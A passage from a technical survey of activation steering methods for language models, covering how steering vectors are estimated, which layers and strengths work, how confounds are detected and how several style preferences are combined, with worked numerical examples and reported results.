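Averaging over the pooled tokens of all answers gives a 400-word answer four times the weight of a 100-word one. *Neural Transparency* (2025) averages within each answer first, so every answer has the same weight. For models that reason before they answer, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) averages only the tokens after the reasoning. If the instruction is still in the context when someone records the activations, part of the vector may represent having received the instruction rather than writing in the requested style.

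Free answers resemble the texts that steering will later produce, but the two groups of answers can differ in many ways besides the preference. *AmbiSteer* (2026), which steers models that read images, notes that paired answers may also differ in length and wording, and that the vector can encode these differences. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) reduces the problem by using 200 sentence pairs per personality trait, matched for length, topic and sentence structure.

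In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) show most clearly how much depends on the source of the contrast. They built risk-taking vectors in nine ways for four open models, keeping the estimator the same where they could. They then measured how the models answered personality questionnaires and how much risk the models took in two gambling games. An effect counted if it clearly exceeded the effects of random vectors.

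Vectors from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and their gambling in none of 40. Vectors from the models' own decisions in a game changed their gambling in all 16 tests but had only weak and inconsistent effects on the questionnaire answers. For a preference about writing, this is a reason to use contrast texts in which the model writes in the preferred style, rather than texts that describe people who write that way.

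### The difference of means

Most of the work above uses one estimator, the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

With complete pairs this equals the average of the pair differences. Suppose activations had only two entries and there were three pairs.

| Pair | Positive | Negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |
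| 2 | (5, 2) | (2, 2) | (3, 0) |
| 3 | (4, 0) | (0, 0) | (4, 0) |
| Mean | (4, 1) | (1, 1) | (3, 0) |

The vector is v = (3, 0). The second entry varies from pair to pair, perhaps with the topic, but it varies equally in both groups and so cancels. Adding v with a strength of 1 moves the average negative activation exactly onto the average positive one. The estimator has nothing to tune and needs only forward passes over the texts.

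Pair 3 contributes twice as much to v as pair 1 because its difference is twice as long. In a real dataset, a few pairs with large differences can dominate the direction. Scaling every difference to length 1 before averaging prevents this. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that examples with larger differences gave vectors with stronger effects, but that much of this advantage disappeared once the vectors had the same length. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the size of the gap between positive and negative activations didn't predict how well steering produced them.

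A behaviour may not have a single correct vector. Braun compared seven ways of writing the prompts for the same behaviours. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but steered about equally well.

### Probes and principal components

A probe is a simple classifier trained to tell positive activations from negative ones. The usual kind is logistic regression:

P(positive | h) = σ(w · h + c)

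The function σ turns any number into a probability, c is a constant, and training chooses w and c to classify the examples as well as possible. The weights w then serve as the steering direction. A probe can use how the entries vary together within each group, which the means don't capture.

That makes it a better detector, but not necessarily a better steering vector. In the example, the first entry minus the second is 0 for every negative activation and 2, 3 or 4 for the positive ones. A logistic probe trained for long enough without other constraints therefore approaches the direction (1, −1), which is 45 degrees away from the difference of means. Moving the average negative activation, (1, 1), three units along the probe's direction gives about (3.1, −1.1). This lowers the second entry below its value in any of the six examples, although its average is the same in both groups. The probe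 uses the second entry only to cancel variation that the two entries share.

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), another classifier, takes the difference of means and corrects it for the spread within the groups. In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) note that the correction changes nothing if the spread is the same in all directions. In their tests, the uncorrected difference generally steered better. They suspect LDA needs many more examples to estimate how thousands of entries vary together.

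*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that some vectors that correctly detect a concept steer the model away from it. Adding such a vector makes the concept look present at the layer where it is added, but later layers represent the concept as absent. The paper proposes testing each vector on held-out examples and reversing its sign if it steers the wrong way.

Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method for making answers more truthful, uses probes only to decide where to steer. As Panickssery and colleagues describe it, the method finds the attention heads where a probe identifies true answers most accurately, then moves those heads' activations along the difference of means.

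The first principal component is the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Applied to all the activations together, it doesn't use the labels at all, so it finds the preference only if the preference is the largest source of variation. In the example it is, and the component lies 12 degrees from v:

| Estimator | Direction (length 1) | Angle to the difference of means |
|---|---|---|
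| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° |
| First principal component | (0.98, 0.21) | 12° |
| LDA | (0.80, −0.60) | 37° |
| Logistic probe | (0.71, −0.71) | 45° |

Suppose topics mattered more, so that the second entry of each vector were 5 times as large. The difference of means would still be (3, 0), but the first principal component would shift to 80 degrees away from it and mostly represent the topic. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) also objects that the direction with the largest variance need not be the one that turns negative answers into positive ones.

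Taking the principal component of the pair differences removes whatever the two members of a pair share, such as their topic. But standard software subtracts the mean before it looks for components, and here the mean is the steering vector. For differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0), it would return (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the correct direction. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary, so someone has to check which way is "more formal". These problems are avoidable, and Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work in which the component and the difference of means were similar. But when labels are available, the component has no obvious advantage over the difference of means.

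### Training the vector on preference pairs

Every estimator so far is based on activations the model had while reading or writing the examples, without testing how adding the vector changes the text. Cao and colleagues' bi-directional preference optimisation (BiPO) instead starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it by gradient descent until adding it makes the wanted answers more probable and the unwanted ones less probable.

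The data are questions, each with a complete answer r⁺ that shows the behaviour and a complete answer r⁻ that shows the opposite. Let R(r) be the probability of answer r with the vector added at one layer, divided by its probability without the vector. The simpler, one-directional version of the method minimises the average of

−log σ( β log R(r⁺) − β log R(r⁻) )

This is the loss from DPO, the training method in the previous section, except that the model's weights stay frozen and only v changes. The constant β is 0.1. When v is zero, both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If v doubled the probability of the wanted answer and halved that of the unwanted one, the loss would fall to 0.63.

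For each batch of examples, the full version either adds v as above or subtracts it, chosen at random with equal probability. When it subtracts v, it also swaps the roles of the two answers, so that training pushes −v to make r⁻ more probable. This trains a single vector to work in both directions, which the simpler loss doesn't guarantee.

For Llama 2 7B, Cao and colleagues trained on 307 to 642 examples per persona and went through them 20 times. Adding the learned vector for power-seeking raised GPT-4's rating of that behaviour from 1.67 to 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 4, and subtracting it lowered the rating to 1.20. This range was wider than with contrastive activation addition.

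Of the methods here, BiPO best addresses the gold example, because it trains on complete answers and on the effect of the vector itself. Training takes more compute, since gradients must pass back through all the layers above the steered one. The loss can also be lowered by anything that separates the two sets of answers, so if most of the wanted answers begin with "Yes", a vector that promotes "Yes" will already lower it.

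### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, c is a constant vector, and fᵢ measures how strongly feature i is present. Training pushes most of the fᵢ to zero. If one feature is active mainly in formal texts, its direction can serve as the steering vector, v = dᵢ. A researcher can check a feature before using it by reading the texts that activate it, but can't check a list of several thousand unexplained numbers this way. Once the dictionary exists, a new preference may need only enough contrast data to find the feature.

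A preference may not correspond to a single feature. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) broke down steering vectors for five traits using a dictionary of 16,384 features. Even the most concentrated vector, the one for autonomy, took 48 features to account for half of its squared length and 315 to account for 95%. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) concludes that steering with these features is harder to evaluate and has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. When a preference is easy to illustrate with examples, the difference of means seems the better starting point.

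### Random projection into more dimensions

Two groups of activations can differ and still have the same mean. Suppose some entry is 3 or −3 in the positive examples and 1 or −1 in the negative ones, equally often. Both means are 0, so the difference of means is 0 as well. Pham and colleagues' method, HiDRA, is meant to capture such differences in spread. It multiplies each activation by a fixed random matrix A, which produces a longer list of numbers (8,192 in many of their tests), and then applies a function φ that leaves positive numbers alone and shrinks negative ones, for example by half. It computes the difference of means d between these longer lists, adds it there, and reverses both steps:

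h′ = A⁺ φ⁻¹( φ(Ah) + αd )

A⁺, the pseudo-inverse of A, maps the long list back to an ordinary activation. Because φ treats positive and negative numbers differently, a group's mean after φ also depends on its spread. Pham and colleagues prove, under some assumptions, that the two groups are easier to tell apart in the larger space if their spreads differ enough.

The proof concerns telling the groups apart, and a small example shows that this doesn't guarantee that steering works. Suppose the positive activations are 3 and −3 and the negative ones are 1 and −1. Let A have two rows, 1 and −1, and let φ halve negative numbers. After applying A and then φ, the positive examples average (0.75, 0.75) and the negative ones (0.25, 0.25), so d = (0.5, 0.5) and the method detects the difference. But adding d with a strength of 1 turns the negative activations into 0.75 and −0.75, so they move towards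 0 instead of towards 3 and −3. In this case steering would work only with a negative strength.

HiDRA nevertheless did well on questions in the format used by contrastive activation addition. On Gemma-2-9B, it raised the probability of the target answer more than the ordinary vector did for five of six behaviours. For the sixth, a preference for short-term rewards, it reached only 0.67, compared with 0.82 for the ordinary vector. The gains may have little to do with the differences in spread that motivated the method. HiDRA also adds computation at every steered token.

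### Pref-CTRL: a new edit at every token

Ashrafi, Jauregi Unanue and Piccardi (2026), in *Pref-CTRL*, store no direction at all. They store a small network, the value model V, which looks at the language model's state at any point in an answer and predicts how good the finished answer will be. At each token they look for an edit u that raises this prediction, by repeating the following step 100 times:

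u ← u + α ∇V(s + u)

Here s is the current state (the activation and the logits), and ∇V is the direction in which V rises fastest. The step size α is usually 0.5. If V were a weighted sum, like a probe, this direction would be the same everywhere and the method would only add one fixed vector. A curved V allows a different edit for each text.

The procedure comes from an earlier method called RE-Control, which trains V only to predict the scores that a separate reward model gives to finished answers. Ashrafi and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. One rewards V for scoring people's preferred answer above the rejected one:

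−log σ( V(preferred) − V(rejected) )

The second term keeps V's scores for the model's own answers close to its scores for preferred answers. This is meant to stop V from becoming so extreme that the edits exploit its mistakes. In several tests, using the first term alone did worse than RE-Control.

The improvement over RE-Control is modest and depends on the judge. With Vicuna-7B on questions from Reddit, a Llama judge rated the edited answers above the human ones 73.5% of the time, compared with 66.8% for RE-Control. With GPT-5.1 as the judge, the figures were 53.7% and 53.5%. Average reward also improved, but the same reward model measured it and supplied the training scores for V.

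Pref-CTRL makes sense for a preference that is hard to illustrate with matched pairs, such as being generally helpful. But for "concise" or "formal", V would need a large set of answers that people or a reward model had compared on that property. Each edit also exists for only one token, so there is no stored direction to inspect or compare with others.

### Detecting a confound

A confound is a property that differs between the positive and negative examples along with the preference. Suppose the second entry in the earlier example rises with the length of an answer, and the formal answers happened to be longer, which adds 2 to that entry in every positive activation. The positive examples become (3, 3), (5, 4) and (4, 2), with a mean of (4, 3), and the vector becomes

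v = (4, 3) − (1, 1) = (3, 2)

The estimated direction has tilted by 34 degrees, so steering with it makes answers longer as well as more formal. A judge who rates only formality won't notice the added length.

More examples don't help, because the extra length is in all of them. Checking whether the pair differences point the same way doesn't help either. Braun found this check useful for predicting how reliably a vector steers, but it can't distinguish a consistent confound from a consistent preference. The differences are now (2, 2), (3, 2) and (4, 2), and all of them lie within about 11 degrees of v.

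The cheapest check is to measure the texts themselves, for instance by comparing the average length of the two groups. Another is to steer some new questions and see whether the answers get longer. A third check uses a separate vector for the suspected confound, estimated from long and short answers in the same style. If this gives u = (0, 1), one can subtract the part of v that lies along it:

v − (v · u)u = (3, 2) − 2(0, 1) = (3, 0)

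The corrected vector should steer formality about as well as the original. If most of the effect disappears, length was probably responsible for it.

Kocielnik and colleagues built risk-taking vectors from direct instructions such as "Flip as many cards as possible". These were the only vectors that seemed to change both the model's questionnaire answers and its gambling, but the instructions also mention large quantities. After the researchers removed twelve directions for wording and quantity, only 32% of the effect on gambling remained.

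Output labels can cause the same problem. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) considers models deciding whether one sentence contradicts another. On the contradictory items, nearly every success was the answer "contradiction" and nearly every failure was "entailment", so the difference between successes and failures was mostly the difference between those two words. Taking the first principal component didn't fix this. The paper tries three remedies: balancing the labels within each group, removing the part of the vector that acts directly on the output words, and swapping what the labels mean in some of the examples.

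To test an existing vector, *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) keeps the direction, layer and strength fixed and changes how the model has to express its answer. If the vector works only with the original answer letters, it probably represents letters rather than the intended behavior. The paper also tests random vectors of the same length, because any large enough vector can change an answer.

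Removing a correlated direction isn't always right. A vector for "concise" should overlap with one for "short", and subtracting the overlap could remove much of what the user asked for. Whether length is a confound depends on the preference, so someone has to decide that before looking at the activations.

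## Choosing the layer and the strength, for one preference or several

Someone with a steering vector can add it at any layer, to any tokens and at any strength, and a bad choice can make a good vector look useless. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama chat model, *TopoSteer* (2026) found that steering at early layers changed little, steering at layer 15 helped, and steering at some other layers gave worse results than no steering.

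### Why the middle layers usually work best

*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested contrastive activation addition at every layer of four models. The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 in Mistral, or roughly 35% to 52% of the way through. In Qwen2.5 they came later, at layers 17 to 19 of 28.

The usual explanation is that a good layer is one where the model already represents the property and enough layers remain to turn the change into suitable words. Early layers tend not to represent the property yet, because the model is still processing what individual words mean in context. Late layers leave too little processing for the change to take effect, because the next token is nearly determined. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) observed this late-layer problem with sparse autoencoder features, which needed more strength the closer the layer was to the output.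 At a layer 86% of the way through a 9-billion-parameter model, 46% of the features didn't reach the target effect at any strength tested.

*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) tested the explanation on emotions in three multimodal models. The best layer for steering was always between 48% and 74% of the way through the model, while the layer where a probe detected the emotion most accurately ranged from 29% to 100%. Probe accuracy is therefore a poor guide to where to steer. The two conditions don't fully explain the best layer either. In MiniCPM, one of the three models, they predicted a layer near 10, but the actual best was 19.

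Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Chatbots*, chose layers by probe accuracy. This probably did little harm, since they steered 16 to 32 layers at once, more than half of each model. Steering many layers isn't reliably better than steering one, though. *First-Order Steering* (2026) tested this on habits such as using analogies and bullet points, and found that the benefit of steering every layer depended on the model.

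The best layer also depends on the preference. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for 20 concepts, such as apathy or a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking, in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026). Some concepts worked at many neighbouring settings, while others worked only in a narrow range. They argue that a study that uses one fixed layer can therefore judge a vector ineffective when it was only applied at the wrong layer.

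Robertson and colleagues' shortcut for choosing the layer requires no steering. For each contrast pair, they take the difference between the two activations at the last token of the prompt. They then measure agreement at each layer as the average cosine between these differences, which is 1 if all point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. Steering was more likely to work well at layers with high agreement. When they restricted an automatic search to the 15 layers with the highest agreement, the search needed 8.2 trials on average, instead of 13.7, to come within 5% of its best result. The shortcut noticeably worsened results in 8 of 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points out of 100.

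Searching for the best settings did not make steering work for every concept. For some concepts, the direction of the differences was consistent within a question but varied between questions. The more it varied, the lower the concept's best score tended to be (a correlation of −0.46), presumably because a single vector can't fit all the questions.

### Which tokens receive the vector

One option is to add the same vector to every token in both the prompt and the answer. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2026) does this at every layer. The model then generates its answer from prompt activations that have also been shifted.

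Another option is to steer only the newest token at each step, as Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) do in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*. Most software stores and reuses earlier computations, so each generated token keeps the steering it received when it was the newest. This option differs from the first mainly in leaving the prompt unsteered, apart from its last token. Skifstad and colleagues say that choosing the best subset of tokens to steer is largely guesswork, because there are too many subsets to test and the best one depends on the model.

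### Why more strength costs coherence

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analyse a simplified model that has learned the probability of every next token perfectly and has no further layers between the steering and the logits. Adding a difference of means there has a simple effect:

new probability of a token ∝ old probability × exp(αM)

M measures how strongly the token is associated with the preference. It is the token's average log-probability after texts that show the preference, minus its average after texts that don't. Suppose the vector is for formality and only four words can come next.

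| Next word | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hereby | 3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.74 |
| therefore | 2 | 0.19 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| so | 0 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| gonna | −1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| The two formal words together | | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

As the strength increases, the probability of "therefore" rises and then falls. A word becomes more likely as long as its M is above the average for the words the model is likely to choose, and that average rises with the strength. Eventually only the word with the highest M still becomes more likely. Between strengths 2 and 4, the text becomes hardly any more formal, but the model switches from mostly writing "therefore" to mostly writing "hereby", even where "hereby" doesn't fit the sentence.

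Taimeskhanov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in eleven real models. At a strength of 200, the most probable next tokens for the concept "joy" included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". They proved that at extreme strengths a transformer's next-token probabilities no longer depend on the prompt, because the vector outweighs everything else in the activations, which the model rescales before computing the scores. The share of answers that showed the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, but it sometimes dropped when punctuation marks became the most likely tokens.

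To measure the effect on general performance, they tested how well the steered model predicts ordinary web text. For small strengths α, the increase in loss is proportional to α², so doubling α quadruples the increase, and very weak steering barely raises the loss. They conclude that steering necessarily degrades performance, but their analysis assumes that the unsteered model predicts perfectly, so any change would raise the loss. Part of the increase also reflects the requested change, since someone who asks for formal answers doesn't want ordinary web text.

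They advise choosing a strength in two steps. The first is to find the strength at which the output clearly breaks down, for instance because a few tokens take nearly all the probability. The second is to choose, below that point, the strength that expresses the concept most while keeping the loss in quality within a chosen limit. The breaking point differs between models. Bo and colleagues could use strengths up to 30 in either direction with Mistral-7B and two Gemma models, but only up to 10 with Qwen2.5-7B.

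### A search for 36 writing preferences

Subbiah and colleagues followed a similar procedure for their 36 style vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B. They took the preferences from PLUME, a benchmark for personalised writing. It has nine kinds of source document, each paired with an imaginary user who wants summaries or emails in a particular style. The user for film reviews, for example, wants summaries in the style of old-time radio, with stream of consciousness, onomatopoeia and vivid imagery. Each kind has 25 documents, which makes 125 summaries and 100 emails to write.

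Language models did all the judging. On short general questions, GPT-4.1-mini gave two scores from 0 to 100, one for expression of the preference and one for coherence. On the PLUME tasks, GPT-4o rated, from −2 to 2, how well the text matched each preference.

The search for one vector went as follows.

1. Try layers 16 and 20, each with strengths 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.
2. For each of these ten settings, let the steered model answer five questions, and average the ratings for expression and coherence.
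3. Among the settings with an average coherence of at least 75, keep the one with the highest expression.
4. At that layer, try strengths up to 0.5 above and below the chosen one in steps of 0.1, and choose again by the same rule.

The search stopped early if a setting scored at least 90 for expression and at least 75 for coherence. Earlier work had often accepted a coherence score of 50.

This search takes little compute, at around twenty settings per vector, but it is coarse. With five questions per setting, the differences between steps of 0.1 are probably mostly noise, and the highest of the twenty averages will tend to overstate how well its setting works. The two candidate layers, 16 and 20, came from earlier work. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, the best layers for Qwen2.5 were 17 to 19, which lie between them. That study tested different behaviours, so layers 16 and 20 may still suit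 writing style, but some of the weak vectors may have been weak only because they were applied at the wrong layer.

The strengths in this search multiply the raw difference of means, whose length varies a lot between models and layers. Judging by the settings the study used for combined vectors, that length averaged about 15 at layer 16 of Qwen and 29 at layer 20, compared with 2 and 4 in Llama. Someone who rescales vectors to length 1 therefore can't reuse the same strength across models or layers.

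### Setting the strength from the current text

A constant strength pushes a sentence that is already formal as hard as one that isn't. Hsu and colleagues compute the strength from the activation instead:

h′ = h + (c · [h, 1]) v

Here [h, 1] is the activation with a 1 added at the end, and c is a list of learned weights for that layer. In the two-entry example from the previous section, the negative activations averaged (1, 1) and the positive ones (4, 1). With v = (1, 0) and c = (−1, 0, 4), an activation of (1, 1) gets a strength of 3 and an activation of (4, 1) gets a strength of 0.

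The weights start at zero. Training adjusts them to make the wanted answers more probable, while the language model and the direction v stay fixed. Ten example answers per task were enough. With Llama-3.1-8B, training took 195 seconds on average. A search over constant strengths took 3,910 seconds because the model had to write and submit answers at every setting.

In all four models, the average score across eleven tasks was higher than with a constant strength. For difference-of-means vectors, it rose from 69.0% to 82.2% in Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 75.9% to 77.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. With vectors from a more elaborate probe, the largest gains were 35 points for avoiding repetition and 34 for solving maths problems step by step. In the two tasks most like a writing preference, the score for positive sentiment rose by 1.5 points and the score for needlessly complicated vocabulary fell by 4.75.

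Some of the gain may also have nothing to do with the text, because the constant-strength baseline used a single number for all layers, while the learned version could use a different strength at each. The learned strengths also worked surprisingly well with random directions. In Llama-3.1-8B, a random direction scored 24.7% at a constant strength and 63.1% with learned strengths, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from training rather than from the meaning of the vector.

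Steering parts of an answer differently does require a strength that varies within the answer. Hsu and colleagues, for example, made one field of a structured output more positive and another more negative, and left a third unchanged.

### Feedback control

Skifstad and colleagues set a target instead of a strength. If v has length 1, the dot product v · h measures how far an activation already lies along the direction. The method compares this with a target β* at every layer and corrects the shortfall:

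h′ = h + (β* − v · h) K v

Without K, this is the rule from the small example above, which adds whatever is missing to reach 4. The rule also pushes back any activation beyond the target. The target at each layer is λ times the length of the difference of means there, so the same λ works across layers of different scale. Someone still has to choose λ, and its effect on how often a concept appeared varied between concepts.

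The matrix K accounts for the later layers. The linear quadratic regulator, a standard method from control engineering, computes K by weighing the remaining error against the size of all the corrections. This requires predicting how a change at one layer will affect the next. Transformer layers aren't linear, so Skifstad and colleagues approximate each one with a linear function near the average positive activation, compute K once, and reuse it for every text.

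This approximation is reasonable only if the straight-line rule is similar from text to text. In Gemma-2-2B, the similarity of the rule's most important components, on a scale from 0 to 1, reached about 0.8 for unrelated prompts in early and late layers. It was lower in the middle layers, where even prompts on the same topic reached only about 0.5. The approximation is therefore weakest where steering usually works best, although measuring the shortfall again at each layer can correct some of the error.

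The main test was reducing how often the model produces toxic text. Comparison with a simpler controller that has the same targets but doesn't predict later layers shows how much K contributes.

| Model | Toxic outputs, unsteered | Simpler controller | With K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.16% | 0.80% | 0.18% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.14% | 0.66% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 3.26% | 0.60% | 0.12% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 3.72% | 0.28% | 0.22% |

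These are reductions by a factor of 17 to 43, somewhat less than the factors of 30 to over 50 given in the paper's text. Both parts of the method seem to help, though K made little difference in the largest model. The trade-off with quality remained. The steered Gemma's text was clearly less predictable to another model, with a perplexity of 12.3 instead of 9.0. When the method made Qwen-2.5-14B more truthful, its score on a general knowledge test fell from 78.8% to 71.7%.

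### Why two preferences interfere

Suppose a user wants two preferences at once, with vectors v₁ and v₂ of length 1. Adding v₂ changes how far the activation lies along v₁ unless the two vectors are at right angles. For example, if v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (0.8, 0.6), the cosine between them is 0.8. Adding both at a strength of 1 moves the activation by (1.8, 0.6), which is 1.8 along each vector instead of 1. With v₂ = (−0.8, 0.6), the cosine is −0.8 and the activation moves only 0.2 along each.

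One fix is to remove from v₂ its component along v₁. The next table compares this with solving for the two strengths that give exactly 1 along each direction.

| | Cosine 0.8: movement along v₁, v₂ | Length of the push | Cosine −0.8: movement along v₁, v₂ | Length of the push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add both | 1.8, 1.8 | 1.90 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.63 |
| Remove the overlap from v₂ first | 1, 1.16 | 1.17 | 1, −0.44 | 1.17 |
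| Solve for the strengths | 1, 1 | 1.05 | 1, 1 | 3.16 |

Removing the overlap stops v₂ from disturbing the first preference, but v₁ still disturbs the second. When the vectors oppose each other, the second preference ends up weaker than without steering. Solving for the strengths fixes both, but it makes the push three times as long, which makes incoherent text more likely.

*Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) uses a method similar to the one in the last row. It transforms the activations so that each preference has its own coordinate, and steers those coordinates separately. Its example is two traits, coordination and power, whose measurements had a correlation of 0.87. Choosing another layer may also change the problem without removing it. *ORBIT* (2026) found that the vectors for the same two attributes could be nearly at right angles at one layer and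 strongly opposed at another.

### Four ways to combine vectors

Subbiah and colleagues first found the best layer and strength for each preference alone, and then compared four ways of combining the vectors.

- Orthogonalized: remove from the second vector its overlap with the first, multiply each by its own strength, and add them.
- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer and strength. If both have the same layer, move one of them down by a layer.
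- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its own strength and take the average.
- Unit norm: rescale each vector to length 1, take the average, and multiply it by one shared strength at layer 16 or 20.

The table shows the results for two preferences on the short general questions.

| Model and method | Average expression | Change from one preference | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, orthogonalized | 46.8 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
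| Qwen, different layers | 49.9 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, tuned mean | 45.4 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, unit norm, layer 16 | 36.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Qwen, unit norm, layer 20 | 56.4 | −20.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, orthogonalized | 56.5 | −15.7 | 56.0 |
| Llama, different layers | 53.0 | −18.9 | 47.7 |
| Llama, tuned mean | 52.3 | −19.9 | 65.0 |
| Llama, unit norm, layer 16 | 46.2 | −25.7 | 94.5 |
| Llama, unit norm, layer 20 | 49.2 | −22.7 | 87.6 |

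Every method expressed the preferences about a fifth to a half less strongly than single vectors had. Only the unit-norm method kept average coherence above 75, but with it one preference often dominated. In Qwen at layer 20, for example, the two preferences scored 63.0 and 49.7.

The table is an imperfect comparison of the methods. When two preferences have different best layers, the orthogonalized method and the tuned mean both fall back on the different-layers method, so for those pairs the three are identical. The methods also differ in steering strength. The different-layers method adds both vectors at full strength. The unit-norm method uses a shared strength of twice the average vector length and then divides by the number of preferences, so with two preferences each vector gets a strength of roughly 1. The unit-norm method's high coherence may simply result from weaker steering. A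 fairer comparison would adjust every method to the same coherence and then compare expression.

The same arithmetic probably explains the results with more preferences. On the PLUME tasks, expression fell for every method as the number of preferences rose to four, and with four, most methods had no effect or a negative one. The unit-norm method's text, however, became more coherent. With four preferences, each vector is added at only about half its natural length, so it disturbs the text less but also expresses its preference less. Subbiah and colleagues likewise suspect that the shared strength has to rise with the number of preferences, which would mean another search for each combination. At the settings they used, unit norm at layer 20 gave the best balance in Qwen and the tuned mean did in Llama. These results also include any loss from moving the vectors to new tasks, which a later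 section covers.

Bo and colleagues had more success combining two preferences, cuisine (Asian or American) and age group (children or adults). They added the two vectors in varying proportions and compared the answers with Yelp reviews of matching places. The answers shifted in the expected direction for both preferences, with slightly smaller effects at large strengths. But they chose the two that overlapped least of their five preferences, and both concern what the model recommends, not how it writes. Some answers were also false. When steered towards adults and American food, Mistral-7B recommended The Slanted Door in San Francisco for its "contemporary American dishes", although the restaurant is known for Vietnamese food.

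### Balancing preferences in the output scores

*MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach of Linear Alignment and Amulet to balance several preferences without steering vectors. For each token, the model runs once without preferences, once with all of them in one prompt, and once with each preference alone, so four preferences require six runs. The method then has four steps.

1. For each preference k, add up log π_k − log π₀ over the tokens written so far, where π_k is the probability with that preference in the prompt and π₀ the probability without any. Call the total R_k.
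2. Give each preference a weight proportional to its starting weight times exp(−R_k/τ), with τ = 1, so that a neglected preference gains weight.
3. Add the weighted log-probabilities from the single-preference runs to those from the run with all preferences. Call the resulting distribution π′.
4. Strengthen the result with 80 rounds of Amulet's update, and pick a token.

If two preferences start with equal weights and have totals of 2 and 1, their new weights are 0.27 and 0.73. This reweighting is a form of feedback, like the control method above, but it uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how well the answer satisfies each preference.

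The totals grow with the length of the answer, but the user's starting weights stay fixed. If someone sets the weights to 80% and 20%, the two preferences become equally important when the first one's total is 1.4 ahead, whatever the answer's length. The starting weights may therefore matter less in long answers, although the combined prompt also states them. In a test with helpfulness and humour, though, changing the weights gave better trade-offs than other methods that don't need training.

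As in Amulet, the rounds in the last step reduce to a single multiplication. At the published settings, they multiply the difference between log π′ and log π₀ by about 1.9, and adding more rounds can't raise that factor above 2. The third step also adds two full sets of log-probabilities, which makes likely tokens even likelier, much as a lower sampling temperature would. Some of the gain might come from this effect.

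Luo and colleagues tested the method on 945 questions with four preferences each, and GPT-4o rated each answer from 1 to 5 on every preference. The table shows the average rating and the average of each answer's lowest rating. OPAD is another method that uses the change caused by a prompt as a reward.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, average | Qwen3-8B, lowest | Llama-3.1-8B, average | Llama-3.1-8B, lowest |
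|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | 3.66 | 2.34 | 3.36 | 2.04 |
| All preferences in the prompt | 4.19 | 3.23 | 3.97 | 2.96 |
| Linear Alignment | 4.19 | 3.31 | 3.87 | 2.98 |
| Amulet | 3.79 | 2.94 | 2.92 | 2.07 |
| OPAD | 4.28 | 3.39 | 4.03 | 3.10 |
| MATO | 4.30 | 3.42 | 4.08 | 3.22 |

Most of the improvement came from writing the preferences in the prompt. MATO added about 0.1 to the average rating and 0.2 to 0.3 to the lowest, which is where a balancing method should help most. With Qwen, it scored only slightly higher than OPAD. Linear Alignment, with all four preferences in one prompt, did no better on average than the prompt alone. Amulet did worse, and with Llama its average was below that of the model without any preferences. Luo and colleagues attribute these results to the single combined signal, which doesn't show which preference the answer has neglected. Amulet's large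 multiplier may be another reason.

With the small Qwen3-0.6B, fixing the weights at their starting values lowered MATO's average rating from 2.99 to 2.88, and also leaving out the 80 rounds lowered it to 2.73. As Luo and colleagues increased the number of preferences from two to ten, ratings generally fell for all methods, but MATO's remained the highest. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about the same as Amulet and three times as long as a model trained on the preferences in advance.

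## Checking that steering works on each input, not only on average

The searches in the previous section chose layers and strengths by average score. A vector with a good average can still push the model the wrong way on many inputs. Finding these inputs requires scoring each one at different strengths. Multiple-choice questions make this easy because the model's whole answer is one letter or word.

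### The logit difference and its slope

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and one of them shows the target behaviour. Tan and colleagues score the model's leaning by subtracting one logit from the other:

m = logit of the target answer − logit of the other answer

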